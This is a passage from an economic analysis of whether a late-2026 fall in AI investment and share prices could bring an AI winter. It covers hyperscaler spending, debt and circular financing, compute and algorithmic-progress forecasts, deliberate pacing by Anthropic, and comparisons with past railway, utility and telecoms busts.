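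None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, and several banks forecast about the same. Goldman Sachs, in a model that Wang and Chen cite, expects AI investment to reach $1.6 trillion a year by 2031.

US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so the four companies' plans come to about 2.3% of GDP in 2026, and spending $1 trillion in 2027 would be around 3%. US telecoms investment reached about 1.2% of GDP in 2000, while railway building in Britain and the United States peaked at two to three times AI's share for 2026. The AI figure is somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because some of the data centers are abroad and not all the spending is on AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

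The hyperscalers' AI revenue is harder to measure than their spending. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, took in $33.2 billion in the third quarter, up 48% from a year earlier. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Both figures include ordinary cloud computing, so they overstate AI revenue and probably understate its growth. Microsoft also had $677 billion of signed business contracts it had not yet fulfilled, 73% more than a year before, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Meta has no comparable cloud business to offset its spending. It said its AI product Muse was expensive to run and would become profitable only after costs fell and revenue grew.

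### Cash, bonds and leases

At first the hyperscalers paid for data centers out of their profits. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion of cash in its latest fiscal year, so it could build without outside funding. But the four companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. If the four largest builders spend $1 trillion in 2027, they will need to borrow or sell shares unless their cash from operations grows by well over $200 billion.

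They have begun to do both. Google announced plans in the spring to raise $80 billion for AI, according to *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects companies worldwide to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 (Minevich, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, 2026).

The terms depend heavily on the borrower. In October, the yield on 2031 bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, passed 16%, while ten-year government bonds yielded a little under 5%. Reuters put CoreWeave's chance of default within five years at nearly 63%, or about 18% a year. If that estimate comes from bond prices, as such estimates usually do, it is probably too high, because yields include a premium for bearing risk on top of expected losses. But a company that has to borrow at 16% can't build many data centers at a profit.

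Under US accounting rules, a company generally records a lease as a liability only when the lease begins, so its reported debts can exclude rent it has already agreed to pay. Meta will own 20% of two data center projects, in Texas and Louisiana, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its share is $8.2 billion, and other investors provide the rest. Meta starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029. The arrangement spares Meta most of the construction cost now but commits it to years of rent, whether or not it still needs the computers.

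At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun, plus $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. British railway investors were in a similar position in 1845, when they had signed up for payments many times larger than the money they had put down. We don't know how much of its commitments Anthropic could cancel or postpone.

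### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which buys cloud computing from Amazon. Critics worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is.

1. Amazon bought a stake in Anthropic, which gave Anthropic cash.
2. Anthropic committed itself to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.
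3. Amazon builds data centers, in part to supply Anthropic, and records Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue.
4. Anthropic uses the computers to train its models and to serve customers, some of whom buy through Amazon's own marketplace.
5. New investors bought Anthropic shares at a higher price, so Amazon raised the value of its stake in its accounts. In the second quarter of 2026 it added about $50.5 billion, a figure that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes from Amazon's quarterly report.

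The gain in the last step was almost as large as Amazon's capital expenditure of about $55 billion in the same quarter. But it was a gain on paper and did not fund any of that spending. It could also reverse, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

The cloud revenue in the third step is sound if Anthropic pays with money from its customers, because the transaction is then an ordinary sale between companies connected by shares. If Anthropic pays with Amazon's investment, Amazon is in effect paying itself. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. So by 2026 revenue from customers could cover its current cloud bills, but not yet its much larger commitments for later years.

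OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, looked worse in 2025. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, mainly for computing. Those payments probably exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue of $13.1 billion, so investors would have had to pay the difference even if all the revenue had gone to Microsoft.

Guarantees create a different risk. Minevich reports that Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments on a data center campus in Ohio. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so the guarantee makes lenders more willing to finance construction. It costs Nvidia little while OpenAI pays its rent, but OpenAI would be most likely to miss payments during a slump in AI, when Nvidia's own sales would also be falling. Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032,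 which would also cost it most in a slump.

The same dollars can also appear in several companies' plans. When Anthropic signs a contract to buy computing from a cloud company, the cloud company may use that contract to justify its own orders for chips. Adding up these contracts therefore exaggerates total demand, and the failure of one large customer would reduce all the contracts that depend on its spending.

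### Whether revenue covers the data centers

The best available summary is an estimate by Warren and Gildea, of the newsletter Exponential View, that revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of data centers in service. The figure depends heavily on how long the chips last, because a chip's price is spread over its working life.

Suppose a company invests $100 billion and divides it as Alphabet does. Alphabet said that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the other 35% to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. Suppose also that the buildings last 20 years and that electricity and staff cost $4 billion a year. If the chips last six years, the yearly cost is $65 billion ÷ 6 + $35 billion ÷ 20 + $4 billion, or about $16.6 billion. Revenue at 143% of that would be $23.7 billion. The table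 keeps revenue at that level and changes only the life of the chips.

| Life of chips | Yearly cost | Revenue as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.6 billion | 143% |
| 5 years | $18.8 billion | 126% |
| 4 years | $22.0 billion | 108% |
| 3 years | $27.4 billion | 86% |

In this example, revenue stops covering the cost if chips last less than about 3.6 years. Microsoft would be more exposed than Alphabet, since about three quarters of Microsoft's recent capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment. The estimate could also be too low. If an estimate of 143% already assumes that chips last four years, and they actually last six, revenue covers about 190% of the cost.

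A chip can keep running for six years and still earn less than its owner expected, because newer chips push down the rent that an old one can earn. Most of its income therefore comes early, so spreading its cost evenly over those years overstates profits at first and understates them later. In a boom most chips are new, so this accounting overstates the whole industry's profits.

Warren and Gildea think revenue must grow 64% a year, or 2.7-fold over two years, to cover the data centers committed for that period. Revenue starts out 43% above the yearly cost, so if that growth would only just cover the cost, the cost must be on course to nearly quadruple. Capacity is set to grow faster than revenue, as it did on the British railways in the 1840s.

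OpenAI's growth forecast for 2027 and Anthropic's recent growth are well above 64% a year. Azure's 48% growth and the roughly 40% that Amazon expects are below it, though their AI business may be growing faster than the rest. Falling prices make the target harder to reach. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively. If the price of a given amount of AI use halves in a year, use has to more than triple for revenue to grow by 64%. Warren and Gildea note that the builders can still cut orders for chips that suppliers have not delivered, which gives them some room to adjust.

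### The fall in AI shares

AI shares began to fall in October. On October 30, after the hyperscalers' results and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.9%. On November 5 it fell another 5.5%, to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed that day's fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. After a partial recovery and a further drop on December 4, the index stood at 24,187, Xinhua reported.

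Chip stocks fell further. The PHLX index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion, or more than 30%, of its market value between its record on October 6 and mid-November, according to CNBC figures cited by Minevich. Mackintosh's figure of a 48% fall by late November is hard to reconcile with this, because Nvidia would have had to lose roughly another quarter of its value in about two weeks, just after reporting that its revenue had more than doubled. The 30% figure is safer to use, and it is well short of the median fall in past technology busts.

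Investors have not stopped funding AI companies altogether. Anthropic went public on November 19, during the sell-off. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The final price was $83, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Dina later put the sum above $100 billion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows. By early December, Anthropic's value had slipped from $1.5 trillion at listing to $1.4 trillion.

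OpenAI has had more trouble. It scaled back a funding round to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and was still trying to complete the round in early December. Two investors told the Financial Times that the company might have to go public at a lower valuation. Investment in AI start-ups worldwide has also dropped, from $239 billion in the first quarter to $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third, according to figures Minevich cites. A few very large deals can dominate such totals, so the drop may partly reflect an exceptional first quarter, but it began well before share prices fell.

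Planned capital expenditure has hardly changed. Between July and October, the upper end of the four hyperscalers' combined plans for 2026 fell from $745 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data center capacity to it. But these plans were made in late October, before the worst of the sell-off, so they can't show how managers responded to it. British railway spending also kept rising for two years after share prices peaked.

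### Use, adoption and GDP

Use of AI was still growing in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%, and would have risen by about 51% without its price cuts. Revenue is an indirect measure of use, and this figure covers only one company. Electricity use is a more physical measure. The International Energy Agency, in figures that Wang and Chen cite, projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The projection includes data centers unrelated to AI, though the agency expects AI data centers to grow faster than the rest.

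AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. Almost fifty years after the first generating stations in 1881, 68% of American homes had electricity. Home broadband spread from 3% to 42% of American adults in about six years. Generative AI reached about 40% of American adults, and more than a billion people worldwide, within a few years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But households paid for wiring and a monthly bill to have electricity, while many people use AI only occasionally and for free. AI is used for 0.5–3.5% of working hours, a share that looks more like the 4% of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1899.

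Building data centers adds less to American GDP than it costs, because some of the money is spent on imports. If a company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP does not change.

A halt to construction would therefore do less direct damage to American output than the size of the spending suggests, and foreign chipmakers would bear some of the loss. The indirect damage could be larger. The economist Aleksandar Tomic, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, warned that a downturn among the technology giants could spread through the wider economy, especially as these companies rely more on debt.

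### Real demand or investors' money

These figures may mean that customers want more AI than companies can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded the company's capacity. Telecoms executives said similar things in 2000, so such statements are weak evidence on their own. Anthropic's costs are stronger evidence. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term capacity. In a glut, the price of spare capacity collapses, as it did for fiber after 2000. In 2026 Anthropic was paying extra to get computing quickly, and its revenue still nearly covered its costs.

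The other reading is that much of the revenue would disappear without investors. OpenAI spends far more than it earns from its products, so some of its customers may be buying only because the price is low. Part of that spending is on research for future models, so OpenAI would not necessarily have to double its prices to break even on the current ones. The cloud companies' revenue includes money that OpenAI raised from investors, and Nvidia's sales depend on the cloud companies' orders. Some of Anthropic's business customers may also be start-ups that depend on venture capital. If these start-ups provide a large part of its revenue, the fall in start-up funding should eventually slow its growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter while start-up funding fell by a third, but start-ups can spend money they raised earlier.

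According to their accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic together had operating costs of about $41 billion in the third quarter and revenue of about $27 billion, so customers covered roughly two thirds of the cost. Revenue covered 97% of Anthropic's costs and about 43% of OpenAI's, which was up from 38% in 2025. Demand can therefore support a very large business, but not everything companies are now building. OpenAI, CoreWeave and the developers who build for them are the most exposed, because they need new money soon and lenders already doubt some of them. Microsoft and Amazon could lose those customers and remain profitable, though they would have much less reason to spend $1 trillion in 2027.

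## How far AI progress depends on continued spending

Internet traffic kept growing quickly after 2000 while investment in networks collapsed, because the cables already laid had plenty of spare capacity. Existing AI models could likewise keep serving customers after a bust. But developers have built their most capable models by using far more computing power each year, so a fall in spending could slow AI research more than the fall in network investment slowed the internet.

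### From money to capability

Money buys the chips, buildings and electricity that supply compute, the calculation available to train, test and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that and better chips for the rest.

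Researchers also find methods that reach the same performance with less compute. They call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. A method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so researchers multiply the compute used by the gain from better methods and call the result effective compute.

Nobody knows precisely how fast AI methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a three- to fourfold improvement a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guessed about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He tried to include post-training, the later stage in which a model practices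 tasks such as reasoning.

A bust would leave many data centers behind, but they may not be very useful for the next round of research. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* quotes Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, who compares data centers to expensive steel plants because they add production capacity, whereas railways opened new markets. The data centers' chips will age within years, and the Harvard economist Shane Greenstein says in the same article that the chips are poorly suited to most other work.

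### A freeze in spending

If developers held training spending flat, better chips would still raise compute 1.49-fold a year. If methods also kept improving tenfold a year, effective compute would grow 14.9-fold a year instead of 50-fold.

AI capability has tended to rise by similar steps each time effective compute grows by the same factor, so the slowdown should be measured by comparing logarithms. Since log(14.9) ÷ log(50) is 0.69, progress continues at 69% of its former pace, a smaller slowdown than the drop from 50-fold to 14.9-fold growth suggests. If methods improve only threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold instead of 15-fold, and the pace drops to 55%.

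Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Small tests can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Other methods reach their full benefit only at large scale. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when researchers trained both with a small amount of compute. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Some of the progress that seems to come from better methods may therefore come from using old ideas at larger scales, and those gains would shrink if compute stopped growing. But the experiment used far less compute than frontier models need, so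 the pattern may not hold for them.

The table shows three versions of the freeze. The last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The column's figures are based on the assumption that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

| Yearly growth | Compute | Methods | Effective compute | Pace of progress | Index points a year |
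|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5× | 10× | 50× | 100% | 14 |
| Freeze, methods unaffected | 1.49× | 10× | 14.9× | 69% | 9.7 |
| Freeze, methods at half pace | 1.49× | 3.2× | 4.7× | 40% | 5.5 |
| Freeze, methods slow as much as compute | 1.49× | 1.8× | 2.6× | 25% | 3.5 |

Models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year, so the middle version of the freeze would slow progress to roughly that rate. Any of the three versions would count as a plateau if AI use kept growing. In the last version, progress would slow sharply enough to meet the research condition for a winter, but a freeze in spending would not meet the funding condition.

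Recent experience suggests the last row is too pessimistic. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. But companies were still buying far more chips that year, so researchers weren't short of compute for experiments, as they would be after a bust.

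### Forecasts with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how many years a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months.

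Their model makes time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Those methods improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. After a short adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizons.

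The last row of the table is based on this assumption. A freeze that cuts compute growth from fivefold to 1.49-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about 28. Going from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a month requires about 4.4 doublings, which would take over ten years instead of about two and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a gentler slowdown, using OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, AI agents first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work toward them happens after compute growth slows.

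A limited test supported the model. It used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which developers had trained models of different sizes using the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the same slowdown would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

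The weakest assumption is that compute, not researchers' time, limits progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts time horizon growth by 45%, compared with 50% without them. But the model deliberately excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could improve methods ever faster without more compute. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend only somewhat, because companies would invest more in better methods. METR also expected AI to speed up the research substantially once it could handle tasks that take tens of hours.

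### Todd's argument and the chips already ordered

Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, pointed out that Nvidia's share price had fallen by more than half in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and saw a good chance that it would do so again. A reader replied that such a crash might slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader argued that compute and methods had improved exponentially because investment and the number of people in the field had grown exponentially, and that a crash would interrupt that growth. In contrast, the reader thought a shortage of money was unlikely to hold the iPhone back, because Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

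Todd agreed that a deep and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but he doubted that a stock market crash would necessarily cause one, because the hyperscalers earn most of their money from businesses that hold up well in a downturn and could keep building. He conceded that this argument had weakened since he wrote the post, as more of the spending now came from debt and the hyperscalers were investing a larger share of their revenue. He also argued that companies had already paid for much of the coming growth in compute. If they cut back now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. This persuaded the reader that falling investment and slower progress were less likely to reinforce each other.

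Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, which supports Todd's argument. The stock of chips already in use would also make a slowdown more gradual. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If last year's sales count as 1 unit and nobody retires old chips, the total in use is 1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² and so on, or about 1.67 units. If companies then freeze their spending on chips, the table's 1.49-fold growth means they buy another 1.49 units in the next year, and the total still grows 1.9-fold. Growth in the total takes several years to fall close to 1.49-fold a year.

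If companies halved their spending on chips and kept it at that level, the funding condition for a winter would be met, but the total in use would still grow by about 45% a year. Retiring old chips would slow this growth somewhat. Similarly, Britain's railway network in the 1840s grew fastest three years after share prices peaked.

Companies can cancel orders for chips that suppliers haven't delivered, and a laboratory can't use existing chips if it can't pay for them. A bust would therefore hurt some developers much more than others. In the comments on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post on the LessWrong forum, one reader expected frontier training compute to grow 200- to 400-fold by 2031 and thought a bust might reduce the final figure by a factor of up to three, a loss of only about one year's growth. Survivors such as Google could hire the failed companies' researchers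 and take over their nearly finished data center sites. Even without a bust, the same commenter expected compute growth to slow from around 2030 to little more than the rate at which chips improve, because companies could not keep increasing their budgets.

Customer revenue could also fund a great deal of research. A reply to another LessWrong post, *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, put the cost of using one gigawatt of AI computing at $10–15 billion a year. A company with about $100 billion of revenue, roughly what OpenAI expects for 2027, could afford about five gigawatts for everything it does. If the past trend continued, it would need that much for training alone by 2028. A leading developer limited to spending its revenue would therefore still have a very large laboratory, but its compute would grow more slowly.

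### Cheaper models and AI researchers

Falling costs would protect the use of AI better than they would protect frontier research. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. This is much faster than most estimates of progress in methods, perhaps partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output. Somebody has to build the larger model first, so this kind of copying can't raise the highest level of capability.

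Companies are also getting more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold. After a bust, a developer could use such gains to serve the same customers with fewer chips and give the freed chips to its researchers.

AI that does AI research could offset far more of a cut. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarizes a study of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. There are similar signs at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a study which found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding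 agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

METR's finding is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which the rate of progress would double only if compute growth rose from fivefold to 25-fold a year. Anthropic's compute may have grown unusually fast, but total AI chip sales grew only about 2.5-fold. The time of human and AI researchers therefore probably matters more than the model assumes, so a freeze in spending would slow progress by less than three quarters.

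O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that faster researchers still have to wait for chips and power to test their ideas. He also notes that the public report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. The study itself gives his objection some support. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive, yet progress only doubled. Either they overestimated the effect, or something other than their time had become the main limit.

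Whether automated research could keep accelerating without more compute depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If doubling all the research ever done more than doubles the efficiency of AI methods, each improvement in AI researchers leads to a larger one, and progress speeds up. Below that threshold, the process fades. Ho found estimates on both sides of it. He thought a runaway process had become less likely, because much past progress seemed to depend on larger training runs, but he still gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within one year. The economist Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July, added that millions of AI researchers might be hard to use well, because someone has to divide up their work and combine the results.

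AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a funding cut would reduce their number as well as their experiments. A company short of cash would be tempted to take compute from research first, because serving customers brings in revenue. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, models a similar shift as a safety policy. It gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research on capabilities and 19% for customers. It estimates that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, by about a year. If this is right, even a severe cut in research compute would postpone the most important advances only briefly. But the estimate depends on Larsen and Dean's view that the feedback loop is close. If it is further off, the longer delays estimated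 by Whitfill and colleagues are a better guide.

### Governments and Chinese laboratories

A government could not easily replace private money on the present scale. If the four largest builders halved their spending plans for 2026, the gap would be about $360 billion a year. But a government could support frontier research for much less, since most data centers also serve customers. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, a five-gigawatt national program would cost $50–75 billion a year. The case for such a program would probably rest on military competition with China, so its funding could disappear if policy changed, as funding for American AI laboratories did in the 1970s.

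Chinese developers would be unlikely to fill the gap alone. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American compute stopped growing, China's would have to grow ninefold to catch up. Chinese models are closer than this ratio suggests, usually 6 to 12 months behind American ones or a little less. Chinese laboratories could therefore keep advancing the frontier after an American bust, but more slowly, and some would no longer have stronger American models to learn from.

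### Shortages and deliberate slowdowns

AI progress could also slow while investors are still eager to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the results before committing more. Larger projects take longer to plan and build, so compute grows more slowly. Growth in AI chip sales has already fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. If chip supply grows at that slower rate, training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely, because the largest training runs would eventually need every chip in the world.

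A shortage of electricity or memory chips would have the same effect on research as a lack of money, but the opposite effect on prices. Developers pay more for computing during a shortage, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, while spare capacity becomes cheap in a bust. A shortage ends when suppliers catch up, but suppliers have a reason to stop expanding during a bust.

A company can also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation to that end and said Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym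 (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work.

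Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a delay of that length would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Both can be right, because Anthropic could lose its place in a commercial race during those six weeks, but its researchers can keep running experiments and use what they learn when training starts.

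Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) point out that cutting research compute has a more immediate effect. A bust would cut research compute, so it could slow research more than any pause Anthropic has announced.

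Anthropic had raised about $81 billion from investors less than two weeks before the delay, so the delay is not a sign of a funding crisis. But if its next model arrives late in 2027, after a year of falling share prices, the delay will be easy to mistake for the start of an AI winter. A better indicator would be whether Anthropic keeps renting all the computing it can use in the meantime, as a company slowing down by choice does, or gives it up because it has run out of money.

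## What the precedents share and what they predict for AI

The table has short answers to the same seven questions for seven past downturns and for AI in December 2026. Dot-coms and telecoms carriers have separate rows because they raised and spent money very differently.

| Case | Who paid for research | What users paid | How the boom was funded | What ended it | Did use fall? | Did technical progress stop? | Recovery |
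|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 1974 | A few government agencies | Almost nothing | Grants | Agencies lost patience; new military rules | Little was in use | It slowed in machine translation and neural networks | About 6 years by the usual account; about 20 for US machine translation |
| Expert systems, 1987 | DARPA and the vendors | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Sales, shares and grants | Cheaper ordinary computers; costly upkeep | Lisp machines, yes; expert systems, probably not | No | About 4 years for DARPA's basic research; about 10 for sales |
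| British railways, 1845 | Private companies | £8.8 million in 1845 | Partly paid shares | Calls on shareholders; too many lines | No, revenue rose 74% in six years | No sign of it | Next building boom in the 1860s |
| US railroads, 1873 | Private companies | Fares and freight charges | Mostly bonds | Investors stopped buying bonds | No, freight rose 75% in six years | No | 10 years for construction |
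| US electric utilities, 1929–32 | Corporate laboratories | Bills from factories and 68% of homes | Layers of debt | The Depression; banks refused to lend more | By 14%, recovering by 1935 | No | Over 10 years for construction |
| Dot-coms, 2000 | Their shareholders | Little | Shares | Higher interest rates | No, online sales quadrupled by 2006 | No | 15 years for the Nasdaq |
| Telecoms, 2000 | Carriers and equipment makers | Over $30 billion a year to WorldCom alone | Debt | Overbuilding; falling prices | No, traffic grew 18-fold in four years | It slowed in fiber optics | Investment never regained its peak |
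| AI, December 2026 | Developers, with customers' and investors' money | $27 billion a quarter to OpenAI and Anthropic | Profits at first, then more debt | Not over, though shares have fallen | No | No, it has sped up | – |

The Lisp machine is the only precedent in which use fell permanently, because customers found cheaper computers that did the same work. In the other cases, companies failed, but most of their tracks, power stations and cables stayed in service. Someone who gives up one company's language model will probably switch to another's, so the Lisp machine is a better precedent for what could happen to individual AI companies than to AI as a whole.

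Technical progress after a bust depended largely on whether the money that disappeared had been funding the research. In the 1930s companies across American industry kept hiring researchers, and after 2000 software and chip makers improved the internet with money from their own sales. Telecoms laboratories relied on carriers' equipment orders and shrank when those orders stopped. AI in 2026 is closer to telecoms, because the companies behind the boom also pay for most frontier research and run it on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

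The type of funding mattered more to everyone else. Basis Point Insight's *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* cites a 2009 history by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who emphasized that bubbles mainly threaten the wider economy when credit funds them and banks take the losses. By that standard, the dot-com bust was fairly mild and the crash of 1873 was dangerous. AI's funding has been moving toward the 1873 pattern. New debt rose from about 9% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 to about 32% by mid-2026, according to *AI: A doomsday scenario lurking in the future* (Som, 2026).

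A bust can hurt the economy even if it spares the banks, because builders cut their spending. The economist Paul Krugman writes that falling capital spending after the Railway Mania pushed Britain into a nasty recession. Odlyzko told Transformer that the crash did not hurt the economy too badly, since it left the major banks untouched. Krugman's account fits better with the fall in railway investment, which equaled 2% of national income in 1848 alone.

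Seven cases can't settle which features mattered most, because the cases differ in too many ways at once.

### Whether revenue rules out a winter

People who rule out another AI winter most often cite AI's paying customers. Marcus, a market trader, bet Remmelt, another user of the Effective Altruism Forum, $25,000 to $5,000 that the AI market would not crash by the end of 2026, because he thought AI products had found their market and users would keep paying.

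In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 being below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's being below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue dropping below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Marcus put the chance of a crash at about 4% and Remmelt at about 25%. Remmelt can no longer win, because OpenAI and Anthropic easily passed their thresholds in both years.

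But Remmelt had thought a crash would most plausibly come in investment, with subscription revenue mostly holding up, and the terms of the bet did not cover that. Before they agreed on terms, he had wondered whether a 40% slump in venture investment in AI start-ups should count. Investment in AI start-ups fell 57% between the first and third quarters of 2026, so he might have won on that definition.

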